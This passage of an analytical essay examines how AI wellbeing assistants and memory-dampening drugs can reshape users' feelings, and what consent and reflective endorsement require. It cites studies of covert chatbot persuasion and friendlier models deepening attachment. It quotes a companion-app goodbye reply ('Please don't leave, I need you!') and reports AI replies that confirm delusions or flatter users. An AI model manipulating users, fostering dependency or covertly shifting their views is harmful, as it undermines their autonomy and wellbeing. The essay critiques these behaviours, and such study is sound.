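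For Erler, it would matter whether the man's loyalty was a reasonable response worth keeping, and whether he gave it up for reasons. If the assistant asked what his father had said, and the man realised that nobody had ever asked him to stay, he changed his mind in the ordinary way. But if his pride in the shop wore down because he read the same phrase three hundred times in the summaries, they worked like Liz's mantras.

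Leuenberger thinks gradual changes to memory are usually less disruptive than sudden ones, because people have time to adjust their stories. But the slow pace is also a danger for the shopkeeper, because there was no single evening when he could have noticed the change and objected. His new story is coherent, but it is less accurate than he thinks because it leaves out the assistant, which may explain a good part of it.

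He would have had outside influences even without the assistant. As Leuenberger says, people form their stories in conversation with others and borrow from their culture's stories. His sister might have told him years ago that the family was using him, but he would have known that this was her opinion and that she never got on with their father. He may, however, take the assistant's summary to be just a restatement of what he wrote.

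### Moral judgements after five minutes with a chatbot

Whether a chatbot can change someone's outlook without their noticing is partly an empirical question. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 54 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and excluded one for incomplete data. The participants rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly and a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep.

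After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the researchers had secretly instructed it to change the person's mind. The chatbot argued that the act was less immoral than the person thought if the rating was above 5, and more immoral if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the direction was random. For the other four acts, the chatbot talked about harmless subjects, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs. Participants then rated the act again, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later.

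| What the chatbot did | People | Rating before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatted about something else | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The persuasive chats moved people in the intended direction, and the change was still there two weeks later. Teng and colleagues say it grew stronger, but the difference between the second and third ratings could easily be due to chance. The chatbot had less effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer, and a small overall shift towards its position had disappeared after two weeks.

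One problem with the design is that the chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people give them a second time. The neutral chats are a poor check on this, because the ratings for those acts already averaged close to the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but pushing some people away from the middle as well would have been more convincing. The neutral chats also had nothing to do with the acts, so they can't rule out that some participants softened their views simply because they spent five minutes thinking about a case they had first judged in 13 seconds.

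The evidence that people didn't notice the persuasion is weaker. Teng and colleagues infer this because participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one. They don't report asking participants whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds. Participants could have noticed the persuasion and still found the two chatbots similarly likeable and convincing.

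The title refers to moral values, but the experiment measured opinions about eight brief scenarios involving strangers. The shopkeeper has known his story for thirty years, which may make it harder to change, and nobody instructed his assistant to persuade him. But he uses the assistant every evening for a year. The experiment makes it more plausible that a chatbot could have a lasting effect on him, but it doesn't show how large that effect would be.

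### Who should interpret a diary?

*Reflective Agency* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines reflective agency as the ability to interpret one's own experiences and decide for oneself what they mean. It starts from Aristotle's view that an action is voluntary only if the person originates it and knows the circumstances. The paper concludes that a journaling tool should let users begin the reflection and find its meaning themselves. The tool should give more help when people need it and less when they don't, leave room for more than one interpretation, and show how it arrived at its suggestions. It should support people's growth over the years as well as relieve their distress.

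The six popular apps that the team compared had mixed results when judged by these principles. Day One mostly offered templates and left people to write. Mindsera produced a summary after each entry and a breakdown of the writer's mood, such as "25% stress and 75% frustration". Only Wysa told users during an exchange that they were dealing with AI, and only when asked. Some of the apps may have changed since.

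The team also surveyed 20 people who had used at least one of the apps. Sixteen preferred to always or mostly start reflecting on their own initiative. Thirteen disagreed that an entry reworded by AI would reflect their own thoughts. Eleven were open to suggestions if they had the final say over what the app recorded, and five wanted no AI input at all. All 20 thought it at least moderately helpful when AI expanded on an entry, for example by asking further questions, but 15 said the same about summaries and tags.

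People wanted more guidance when they were sad or anxious than when they were happy. This need not conflict with their wish to stay in charge. Kim and colleagues cite Aristotle's example of a sailor who chooses to throw his cargo overboard in a storm, though he would never do so in good weather. In the same way, a grieving woman can choose to let an assistant lead the conversation for one night.

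Kim and colleagues conclude from a survey of 20 people's preferences that too much automation can erode people's agency. The survey can't show that, because it didn't measure whether anyone had become worse at interpreting their own life. It does suggest that users may not object to the feature that matters most in the shopkeeper's case, since ten of the 20 found summaries and tags very helpful and only one found them unhelpful.

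### Measuring who names the feeling

Ryan Kim has proposed a measure called the interpretive override score, which *When Good Design Becomes the Problem* defines as the share of turns in a conversation in which the system interprets the user's emotion before the user does. For example, a turn counts if a woman writes only that she did not call her brother back and the assistant replies that she sounds resentful. In a simulation, the score fell from 32.4% to 14.1% when the system disclosed what it was doing and let users opt out.

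In *Who Gets to Say How You Feel?* (2026), Kim describes the same figures as measuring how often the system contradicts what users say they feel. This is a different measure, since an assistant can name a feeling first and be right, or contradict one the user has already named. Kim also credits the improvement to a fuller set of safeguards, which make the system ask the user when it is uncertain or when the user's stated preferences rule out an interpretation. With these safeguards, the system left about 70% of decisions to the user.

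That makes the improvement hard to interpret. The system became more careful if the score covers only the cases it still decided for itself. If the score covers every turn, the system may have overridden users in nearly half of those cases, a higher rate than before. The simulation also involved no human participants. Kim planned a study with 48 participants but had not carried it out when the paper appeared.

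The principle behind the score is Kim's view that people should remain the final interpreters of their own emotions, and it does not depend on these numbers. Kim describes a job applicant whom an automated interview system marked down for low enthusiasm. The applicant had been nervous, and restraint is a sign of respect in her culture, but she had no way to correct the rating. In *Affective Sovereignty and the Epistemic Gap*, Kim adds that final interpreters can still be mistaken, which makes the principle compatible with Erler's view of Oscar. Oscar may be wrong to deny that being gay is part of who he is, but that does not entitle an assistant to record it in his profile against his wishes.

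The score would probably miss what happened to the shopkeeper. He gave his own reason for staying before the assistant said anything, and the summary reworded that reason without openly contradicting it. Kim acknowledges that the score was not built to detect such rewording and wants to develop a second measure that does. If many people's diaries are reworded in the same way, their stories may also become more alike, much as Erler fears that people like Liz will make themselves more like Sonya. Kim cites a study of 351,734 stories about relationships, in which people's emotional expression covered a range about 1.7 times as wide as a language model's. The study compared texts, so it does not show that people who use such a model start to feel or write more narrowly.

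The shopkeeper could learn more from his own diary if the app has kept his original entries as well as its summaries. It could show him what he wrote about his father in the first week next to what he wrote last night. He might decide he understands his life better now, or he might notice that "putting my own needs aside" was never his phrase. One respondent in Kim and colleagues' survey already used a journal this way and said that "being able to remember what I was thinking in certain periods" helped with setting goals.

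## Relief now and what the user values on reflection

The shopkeeper can see from his diary how his story changed, but not whether the change did him any good, because that depends on what counts as good for him.

Suppose a teacher has not spoken to her oldest friend since they quarrelled over an unpaid loan, and she talks to an assistant about it every weekday evening for four weeks. We could judge the assistant by how she feels (hedonic relief), or by whether she gets what she cares about when she is calm and informed, which is being friends again. We could also hold that close friendship is part of a good life for anyone, so losing it would be bad for her even if she stopped wanting it.

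These measures often agree, but they would disagree if the assistant soothed her so well that she no longer missed her friend. She would feel better and have no unmet wish, because the wish would be gone. Only an independent standard of living well would give a clear reason to call this a loss. The President's Council on Bioethics relied on such a standard when it objected to the murder witness's calm, even though that calm might never have bothered him. The difficulty is that someone has to decide what belongs in the standard.

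### The experience machine

The best-known argument against judging a life by how it feels comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In 1974 he asked readers to imagine a machine that could stimulate their brains so that they seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank. They could choose a lifetime of experiences in advance, and once inside they would believe the experiences were real. Nozick thought we would refuse. If he is right, we care about more than our experiences, because the machine would supply better ones than ordinary life does.

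We cannot tell from the refusal what else we care about. The teacher might refuse because she wants her actual friend back, not a convincing copy. Someone else might think life in the tank would be poor even for a person who had thought it over and wanted it. To separate these reasons, we have to imagine a calm, well-informed man who still chooses the tank. If we think he has made no mistake, we are judging by the values he holds on reflection, but if we pity him, we are using a standard independent of those values.

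Kolber replies in a footnote that Nozick's example shows at most that we want some connection to the real world, not that we object to every illusion, such as a drug-induced impression that one never witnessed an atrocity. He adds that, for all we know, we are already in such machines, and he doubts that we would choose to unplug. If people would stay in the machine but would not enter it, their refusal to enter may only reflect the status quo bias that he also finds in the Council.

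His point about illusions is fair. The reversed example is less convincing, because a woman who unplugged would lose everyone she believes she loves. She might stay because she is attached to them, not because she doesn't care whether they are real.

An assistant is most like the machine when it pleases the teacher by telling her something false, such as that her friend is bound to ring soon. Helping her write a letter might please her just as much, and a measure of how she feels that evening would not distinguish the two.

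### Redeeming a memory or recovering sooner

Nozick's machine offers pleasure, whereas people with traumatic memories mostly want pain to stop. Gilbert Meilaender, a theologian who sat on the Council, thought they should hesitate too. In *Why Remember?*, an essay for First Things, he argues that a human life has the form of a story, and that nobody can know the full meaning of an event before the story ends, so someone still living it can't judge a memory worthless. He thinks it is better to "redeem" painful moments by fitting them, with other people's help, into a life that gives them new meaning. One of his examples is the son of Martin Bormann, Hitler's private secretary, who entered a monastery because he could not otherwise live with his family's name. Meilaender suspects the son would have been a lesser person if he had forgotten who he was.

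Kolber replies that a life story can be coherent even if some of its memories are dampened. He adds that almost nothing good can be made of some events. After an airliner crashed in San Diego in 1978, desk clerks and baggage handlers had to collect the bodies, and many were too distraught to go back to work. They should never have had to collect the bodies, so it is hard to see why they should have to carry the memory at full strength. Many other people try to make something good of a trauma and fail.

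Kolber gives the example of a patient who spends ten years coming to terms with an event when he could have done it in two with a drug. Kolber says Meilaender might call this patient heroic, but others might call him extremely obstinate.

Kolber has the better argument if the patient reaches the same understanding either way, because the other eight years then add only suffering. Meilaender could answer that some kinds of understanding come slowly, but neither man offers evidence about how people recover. Meilaender's essay is also mostly about erasure, and he writes as if beta-blockers stopped memories from forming. A dampened memory would still contain the facts that the patient needs for a larger story. If the drug works as Kolber supposes, the patient suffers less, gets the peace he wants sooner, and still does the work that Meilaender admires.

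The Council worried that people who take pills for painful experiences will not learn to deal with sorrow. Kolber treats this as a question for science, because doctors and patients would not want a drug that left people worse off overall.

The same question arises about an assistant that does its user's coping for her. *When AI helps too much* (Badawi and Dolatabadi, 2026) describes a test in which five language models produced 42,230 replies using 1,576 real counselling conversations. Clinical experts and trained reviewers scored the replies on 20 features, such as whether they gave directions or asked open questions. In longer conversations, all five became more directive and asked fewer open questions. A user who gets such replies has less interpreting left to do, which would trouble Meilaender. But the scores cover only the replies, so we don't know whether people who receive them cope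 worse afterwards.

### A month with a friendly model

To compare relief with something more lasting, researchers have to follow people for weeks. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers controlled how strongly the model encouraged a relationship by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity or subtracting it. At one extreme, the model joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user, while at the other it was cold and formal. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to either discuss emotional and personal matters with the model or debate British policy with it.

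On the first day, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because people had come to find the friendly versions less engaging and the cold ones more so. The friendly versions also improved people's mood right after a conversation more than the cold ones did, by 2.5 points on average, but this benefit shrank over the month. People did not find them any more helpful. At the end of the month, the two groups did not differ measurably in loneliness, social contact or emotional health, which combined anxiety, depression and general wellbeing.

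The choice of topic did make a small difference. People who had talked about their feelings ended with worse emotional health than people who had talked about politics, by 0.06 of a standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.11). This does not show that the emotional conversations did harm. In a second study by Kirk and colleagues, 1,506 people talked to the model only once. A month later, the emotional group was no better or worse off than these people, while the political group was better off by 0.09. (The printed interval, 0.08 to 0.25, is not centred on that figure, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint.) The researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that debating policy helped people a little and that talking about their troubles had no effect.

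Friendliness also made people more attached. Those who used the friendly versions felt sadder when conversations ended and wanted future AI companionship more. The effect was strongest for a moderately friendly version, and the researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway to that level of friendliness.

Kirk and colleagues classify 23% of all participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, which they regard as a sign of dependency. That figure overstates the problem, because they sorted everyone into four groups by whether wanting and liking rose or fell, and random fluctuation would put a fair number of people in each. The comparison between versions is better evidence. It implies one extra person with this pattern for every 23 who used a friendly version instead of a cold one.

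### Advice people follow and replies they like

People might gain more if they bring the model a specific problem. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either their hobbies or their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. But 59.5% of the hobby group said so too, which suggests that some of the advice was easy to follow or that people are quick to say yes when asked. When the model had personal information about the user, the share rose from 73.6% to 77.7%. Even among people with the most serious problems, 62% reported following the advice.

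Getting advice briefly lowered people's wellbeing compared with talking about hobbies, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. This is limited evidence against AI advice because both groups talked to a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether either conversation was better than none. A wellbeing questionnaire can also fail to measure whether people got what they wanted from the advice. If the teacher rang her friend and they had a painful first talk, she might score lower that week even though she was getting what she hoped for.

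Users' ratings can mislead in another way. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a user comes away with false beliefs, lets the AI make her moral judgements, or hands over decisions that ought to express her own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common severe kind, in which the AI confirmed delusions or made things up, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind.

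The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs up more often than average. Approval was well below average where the user had acted on the AI's words and visibly regretted it, for example after sending a former partner a message that the AI had drafted. But it was above average where the user had come to believe something false, a harm that users can mark down only if they notice it.

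The ratings do not show that users would have rejected a better reply, because they never saw one. Not every such user is mistaken either, since a man who asks for a finished message and gets it has some reason to be pleased.

### Twenty sessions with two assistants

Which of two assistants seems to help more can depend on when someone measures the effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose the teacher could use either assistant for her 20 sessions. Assistant A raises her mood by 10 points on the first evening and by one point less each evening after that, until it has no effect from the eleventh evening on. Assistant B raises it by 4 points every evening.

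| Session | Lift from A | Lift from B | Total so far, A | Total so far, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 49 | 28 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 55 | 40 |
| 14 | 0 | 4 | 55 | 56 |
| 20 | 0 | 4 | 55 | 80 |

A developer who compared first-session ratings would choose A. So would one who ran a trial for two working weeks and added up the ratings from every evening, because A leads by 55 to 40 at that point. B's total doesn't pass A's until session 14.

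Real differences are probably less dramatic. In the month-long trial, the first day's ratings overstated the friendly versions' lead, but people still found those versions more engaging in the last session. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the cold versions would have caught up at around session 32, but nobody knows whether the trends would have continued that way.

A longer trial corrects the choice only if mood is what matters. The teacher wants her friend back, but both totals would be the same whether or not they ever spoke again. B might even be pleasant every evening because it makes the quarrel easy to live with. Suppose a third assistant, C, asks her in the second week what she said about the loan. She is miserable for several evenings, and her total for the month is only 30, the lowest of the three. But she realises that she was unfair, writes to her friend, and they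 meet, which is what she wanted and what neither A nor B helped her do.

The developer could try to repair the sum by adding a bonus of k points for a mended friendship. C then beats B if

30 + k > 80

that is, if k is more than 50. But no amount of data about her mood can show whether k should be 40 or 60. The teacher herself would have to say how much the friendship matters to her, and her answer may depend on when someone asks.

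### Asking before and asking after

Reflective endorsement, the approval a user would give with full information and time to think, seems the natural way to settle this. But a real user has to give her approval at a particular time, and asking her has problems whether it happens before or after the assistant has influenced her.

If she answers beforehand, she may be answering out of distress. On the night of the quarrel she might agree to anything that stopped the hurt, including advice to forget her friend. Meilaender has the same doubt about a mother who has just seen her child murdered. He grants that she can consent to a drug, but asks how she could know at that moment whether taking it was wise.

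If she answers afterwards, her approval, like the shopkeeper's, may result from the change. Suppose the assistant has persuaded her that her friend was always manipulative. She no longer wants the friend back, and she is grateful to the assistant. If her gratitude is enough to justify what the assistant did, any assistant can pass the test by changing people's minds thoroughly enough.

Some evidence suggests that using AI changes the attitudes people would use to judge it. In the month-long trial, people who had used a friendly model wanted more AI companionship than those who had used a cold one. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships, including how to repair a strained one, with a model on five consecutive days. They report that taking advice from AI can shift how willing people say they are to seek advice from other humans. People's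 views of the AI's competence and usefulness also changed over the five days, as did how close they felt to it. Most of that change came from repeated use rather than from the model having more information about them, so an assistant with no memory of its user could have a similar effect.

One solution is to ask the teacher while she is calm, before anything has gone wrong. She might tell the assistant that if she ever falls out with someone close, it should remind her to ring them. Meilaender considers this kind of advance permission for rescue workers, who know they may face horrors, and doubts that anyone can think such an experience through before having it. This objection is serious for disasters but weaker for quarrels, because most adults have had several and know how they behave in them.

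A stricter fix is to require that the user approve of a change both before and after it happens. This would rule out the assistant that turned her against her friend, since she would have rejected that beforehand. It would also rule out many good changes. For example, the thief who came to hate stealing would not have agreed in advance to become honest.

Philosophers and economists often replace a person's actual approval with what she would want if she knew everything relevant and had no biases. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Stack Alignment* that somebody must first decide what counts as full information or as a bias, and that a person's preferences cannot settle this. For example, somebody must decide whether the fully informed teacher should recall every insult vividly or only know that there were some. That decision requires a view of what matters in a friendship,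 which brings back part of the independent standard that reflective endorsement was supposed to replace.

Edelman and colleagues propose that AI systems represent people's values in more detail, including their reasons for holding them. A system might then be able to tell whether the teacher had reconsidered her friendship or had only given in to pressure. They acknowledge that this approach is still mostly theoretical.

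The most practical fix is to apply DeGrazia's test and look at how the change came about. The assistant could show the teacher everything it had said about her friend, and she could stop using it for a few weeks before deciding. Kolber mentions a patient who felt, after starting the antidepressant Prozac, that she had been drugged for years and was now clear-headed. When she stopped taking it, she said, "I am not myself." Kolber uses her case to show that a deliberate change need not feel alien. It also shows why a pause is informative, because she still identified with her medicated self while off the drug.

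A pause does not completely remove the circularity, since the person judging the change has still been through it. But during the pause, an opinion that depends on the assistant repeating it will probably fade, while one backed by a good reason will usually last.

A user's approval is evidence, but not proof, that an influence was good for her. It counts for more if she gives the same answer when she is upset and when she is calm, before the change and after it, and with the assistant and without it. Where her answers conflict, the assistant should prefer relief that leaves the question open. If she has quarrelled with a friend, for example, it can help her get to sleep that night without telling her that she is better off alone. She can still ring her friend next week if she sleeps now, but she may never ring if she has come to believe that the friendship was worthless.

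### Training for longer horizons

Developers cannot question every user like this, but some researchers want them to build later outcomes into training. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make the fullest proposal in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, which also separates sympathy from endorsement. They want companies to offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for long-term wellbeing. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous signals from a romantic interest. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply on any one evening, but over several weeks such replies can delay an honest look at the relationship. A rater who sees one reply at a time has no reason to mark any of them down.

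Of the signals they suggest, the easiest to collect is a score for each reply, based on features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user to live with uncertainty or to consider another person's view. Badawi and Dolatabadi's scores are similar. Someone would still have to show that people who receive such replies do better in the long run.

A more expensive method is to train a second model to predict, from part of a conversation, how things will turn out, and to use its predictions as a reward. This gives the assistant feedback at every step, but people still have to define a good outcome first. The most expensive method is to ask users days or weeks later whether they regret what they did, and to train the assistant to favour the kinds of conversations that turned out better.

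With all these methods, it is hard to tell what caused a change. If the teacher mends her friendship in the fourth week, the reason may be a question the assistant asked on the third evening, something her brother said, or the friend's birthday. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a paper from Google, point out that AI is one of many influences on people, and that studies that follow people over time are hard to run on a large scale.

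The effects are also likely to be small. A simple comparison would need about 4,400 people for each version of a model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, like the one between emotional and political conversations. Adjusting for people's health at the start would reduce that number, but developers release new versions often, and each would need its own trial. Follow-ups also require companies to ask about people's private lives. Anderson and colleagues accept that this is a risk and want the questions to be voluntary and few, which makes it even harder to collect enough answers.

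Denton and colleagues warn companies against using a measure they already have, such as whether people come back. They base this on what happened with recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos and posts people see. Developers first trained these programs to win clicks. When clicks proved a poor guide to what users wanted in the longer run, many developers switched to "long-term value", which they usually measured by whether people kept using the service. By that measure, an assistant would score very well if it made the teacher dependent on it, and badly if it helped her make up with her friend and she then needed it less.

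Anderson and colleagues suggest standard life satisfaction questionnaires, which would be better than counting visits. These still may not capture what a particular person was trying to do, and Denton and colleagues add that ideas of wellbeing differ between cultures. Anderson and colleagues also suggest measuring outcomes tied to the decision in question, which seems more promising. The teacher could say at the start what she hopes for, and a month later whether she got it and still wants it. If she no longer wants it, someone should find out why before counting the month as a success.

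Training on broader judgements of quality does not remove the need for such measures. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude answer each one up to 32 times, and used the reward model to select the best answer. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as Claude's ordinary answers. The reward model therefore did not steer Claude away from such replies, although raw user ratings might have pushed Claude towards them.

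### Developers' written rules

The AI developer Anthropic trains its model Claude on a document it calls a constitution. In the version published in January 2026, the company asks Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and not to flatter them or encourage reliance on it that is not in their real interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. When people come to Claude for emotional support, it may provide this while encouraging them to have other sources of support.

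In the Model Spec, OpenAI's counterpart, the company tells its models not to be sycophantic. In October 2025 it added a section on users' ties to other people, which says an assistant should not encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself, even if the user thinks of it as a companion.

Both companies therefore hold that pleasing the user is not enough. OpenAI's rule about isolation is easier to check, because a tester can look for replies that discourage the teacher from seeing her friends. Anthropic's rule about reliance covers more cases, but it depends on what the user would endorse on reflection, and it is hard to decide when to ask. Claude may have to guess what the teacher would endorse from one conversation, on an evening when she is upset. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations has less to guess. If she said in the first week that she wanted her friend back, it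 can ask her in the third week whether she still does, and if not, what changed her mind.

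## Consent to having one's feelings changed

In Time (2007), the surgeon Scott Haig described a patient, Ellen, who needed a biopsy of a lump on her collarbone and was more afraid of the anaesthetic than of the lump. Haig agreed to numb only the area around the lump, on condition that an anaesthesiologist stayed in the room. Ellen insisted that she did not want to be made unconscious, but she accepted "some sedation" if the doctors thought it necessary.

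Haig sent a piece of bone to the pathologist, stitched Ellen up, and chatted with her while they waited. The pathologist called over a faulty intercom. He could not hear Haig telling him to wait, and he announced to the whole room that it was a really bad cancer. Ellen began screaming about her children. The anaesthesiologist immediately injected propofol, which puts people to sleep and, according to Haig, erases their memory of the last few minutes. She woke ten minutes later, cheerful and unaware that she had slept.

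Haig told her that the procedure had gone smoothly and that they would have to wait for the final report. He planned to give her the bad news at a better time. She died of the cancer about six years later, and he never told her about the intercom. More than a decade after the biopsy, he was still not sure that this was right.

Haig kept quiet because he believed the drug had removed Ellen's memory, but he may have been wrong. In *Propofol Modulates Early Memory Consolidation in Humans* (Moon, Esfahani-Bayerl et al., 2020), surgical patients learned 15 words before their anaesthetic. Those who received propofol about 13 minutes later typically recalled 67% of the words that afternoon, compared with 87% for people who had no general anaesthetic, but they recognised the words about as well as the others. Propofol given after about 105 minutes had no effect. A senior anaesthetist consulted for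 a note to *Memories removed* (McCredie, 2014) doubted that the drug removes earlier memories at all. It may have worked better on Ellen because she received it within seconds, but Haig does not say that anyone ever asked what she remembered.

### Had Ellen agreed to it?

Kolber (2008), in *Freedom of Memory, Part 2*, doubts that Ellen's consent covered the injection. She had agreed to sedation if necessary, but she was probably thinking of physical pain, not bad news. The law lets doctors treat a patient without consent in some emergencies, and that exception might have applied if she had thrashed dangerously. Otherwise, Kolber finds it questionable to use the exception to override her earlier request. The doctors could have been liable for negligence or even battery, though he suspects no prosecutor would have pursued people who meant well.

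The injection also erased some of the evidence against the man who gave it. Kolber thinks a charge of obstructing justice would be unlikely to succeed, since no court case was expected and the anaesthesiologist could have argued that he chose the lesser evil. But while a patient who gets a treatment she did not want can usually complain, Ellen could do so only if someone who had been in the room told her what had happened.

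Walter Glannon, who devised the case of the scientist's bad talk, defends the anaesthesiologist. He argues that nobody could have foreseen the accident, that the memory might have harmed the patient, and that she was too distressed to make an informed decision. He adds that by the time anyone had explained the choice, the drug would no longer have worked.

This is a good defence of what the anaesthesiologist did in those few seconds, but the accident was more foreseeable than Glannon suggests. Everyone in the room knew that a nurse was supposed to hold a telephone to Haig's ear so that an awake patient would not hear the result. They could have asked Ellen beforehand what she would want them to do if she heard something terrible. The defence also does not cover the years of silence, and Glannon treats what the doctors should have told her as a separate question. If Haig had told her a month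 later, she could have asked other doctors never to do it again.

### Knowing what one is agreeing to

Consent is valid only if a person knows what the treatment is likely to do, can decide, is free from undue pressure, and can change her mind. Treatments that change feelings make each of these conditions harder to meet.

Meilaender and the Council had doubts about consent because a patient has to take propranolol before anyone can tell whether the memory will ruin his life. Kolber replies that preventive medicine always involves this kind of uncertainty. For example, some women with a high genetic risk of breast cancer have their breasts removed, although many of them would never have become ill. Kolber thinks a doctor only has to explain the likely harms and benefits. That is a good reply, but an honest explanation of propranolol after an accident would now have to include the trials that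 found no benefit.

A chatbot's user has less information on which to base her consent. Nobody can tell her how a month of conversations will affect her in particular, and the company can change the assistant's style with an instruction she doesn't see. The company could still tell her what the assistant is designed to do and what trials have found on average, for example that friendlier models made people want more AI companionship.

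An assistant often has no obvious moment to tell a user that it may change her feelings. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 Americans who used general chatbots for emotional support. Most had started with practical tasks such as schoolwork or planning and drifted into talking about their relationships and worries. One, who could not remember how it began, said, "I don't think I actually realized it was happening". Unlike patients, who have to accept a pill before it can affect them, these people had never decided to let a chatbot influence their feelings. An assistant could ask for consent when the subject first turns personal, though a long notice at that point would be unkind to someone in tears.

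### Deciding while upset

The Council also has doubts about the patient's state of mind. Kolber describes a man who arrives at hospital after a car crash, shaken but conscious, and must decide whether to lose part of a limb now or risk losing all of it later. Doctors ask for his consent as long as he meets fairly minimal standards of competence. Kolber argues that a man who can make that decision can also decide about his memory of the crash.

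The comparison shows that being upset does not make someone incompetent. But the amputee can later resent his decision, whereas a drug that works may remove some of what would have made a person regret taking it. Relatives or a court can decide for someone who is incompetent, but Kolber concedes that within six hours, reaching relatives would be hard and holding meaningful proceedings would be virtually impossible.

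When a user asks a chatbot to change how she feels, nobody checks whether she is fit to make that decision. This matters little if she wants help breathing slowly until she can sleep, since a mistake would do her almost no harm. It matters more if she asks the chatbot at two in the morning to convince her that her marriage was a sham. The more lasting the change she asks for, the more reason the assistant has to wait until she has slept and then ask whether she still wants it.

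### Pressure from insurers, employers and courts

A patient can fully understand a treatment and still take it because someone has made it hard to refuse. Kolber worries that insurers might pay more readily for a dampening drug than for psychotherapy, which costs more. Patients could then feel pushed to dampen memories they would rather work through with a therapist. He also imagines a city that saves money by requiring its police, firefighters and paramedics to take the drug so that they don't form traumatic memories at work. As public employees, they might be able to challenge this requirement under the US Constitution.

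Courts could add to the pressure to accept dampening. An injured person usually cannot recover damages for harm that reasonable treatment would have prevented. If a driver hits a man who then refuses for a week to let doctors set his broken leg, the driver need not pay for the extra harm. If dampening became routine, the driver's lawyer could make the same argument about nightmares the man chose not to have treated. Kolber notes that courts have mostly not applied the rule to emotional injuries, but he expects this could change as treatments improve. Courts already tend to reduce damages for Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse surgery on religious grounds, so they might also reduce damages for someone who refuses dampening out of a deep wish to keep their memories.

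A wellbeing assistant is much cheaper than a therapist, so insurers and employers would be tempted to use it in the same way. An insurer might cover sessions with a counsellor only after a month with its chatbot. An ambulance service might hand out an app that asks crews how they feel after each shift, and a paramedic who ignored it might fear that her manager would notice. Her consent would be worth more if the service never learned whether she used the app and she could see a human counsellor instead.

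### Changing one's mind afterwards

People can usually withdraw their consent, but someone whose feelings have changed may no longer have a reason to. If the driver who hit the cyclist had taken a drug that removed her remorse, she could have stopped taking it at any time, but she would not have missed the remorse.

The remedy is to give people the information they need to object. Haig could have told Ellen what happened. An assistant can keep a record of its conversations, like the shopkeeper's diary, and agree with the user on a date to review it.

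It should also be easy to leave, which companies do not always want. De Freitas, Oguz-Uguralp and Kaan-Uguralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, used a chatbot that imitated popular companion apps to test replies to a user's goodbye. One reply was "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" General chatbots can also be persistent, though less dramatically. One of Vecchione and colleagues' participants ordered a chatbot to stop asking questions but still could not get the last word.

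### Instructions given while calm

Deciding in advance avoids some of these problems. Between one and two in every thousand surgical patients become aware under general anaesthetic, and some are badly traumatised. Kolber (2014), in *The limited right to alter memory*, thinks patients should ordinarily have the chance to block such a memory, which he regards as a rare case with little downside. Shepherd, in *Minimizing harm via psychological intervention*, suggests telling patients beforehand that they might wake up and what it would be like, which he thinks could respect their autonomy and make the experience less harmful. The conversation would frighten some people, and Ellen was already frightened, but she might have preferred that to having others decide for her.

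In a sense, she had already given an instruction when she said she did not want to go under. She said it calmly, after talking to her surgeon, and her screaming when she heard the news did not cancel it.

It is harder to know what to do when someone refuses what she asked for earlier. If she understands what she is refusing, the later refusal should usually take precedence, because she may have learned something since. Suppose a woman has told her assistant to talk her through breathing exercises whenever she panics, even if she objects. One night she tells it to stop because she has just learned that her landlord is evicting her and she needs to think. The assistant should stop, because it cannot examine her and she is probably right that the exercises will not help with the eviction.

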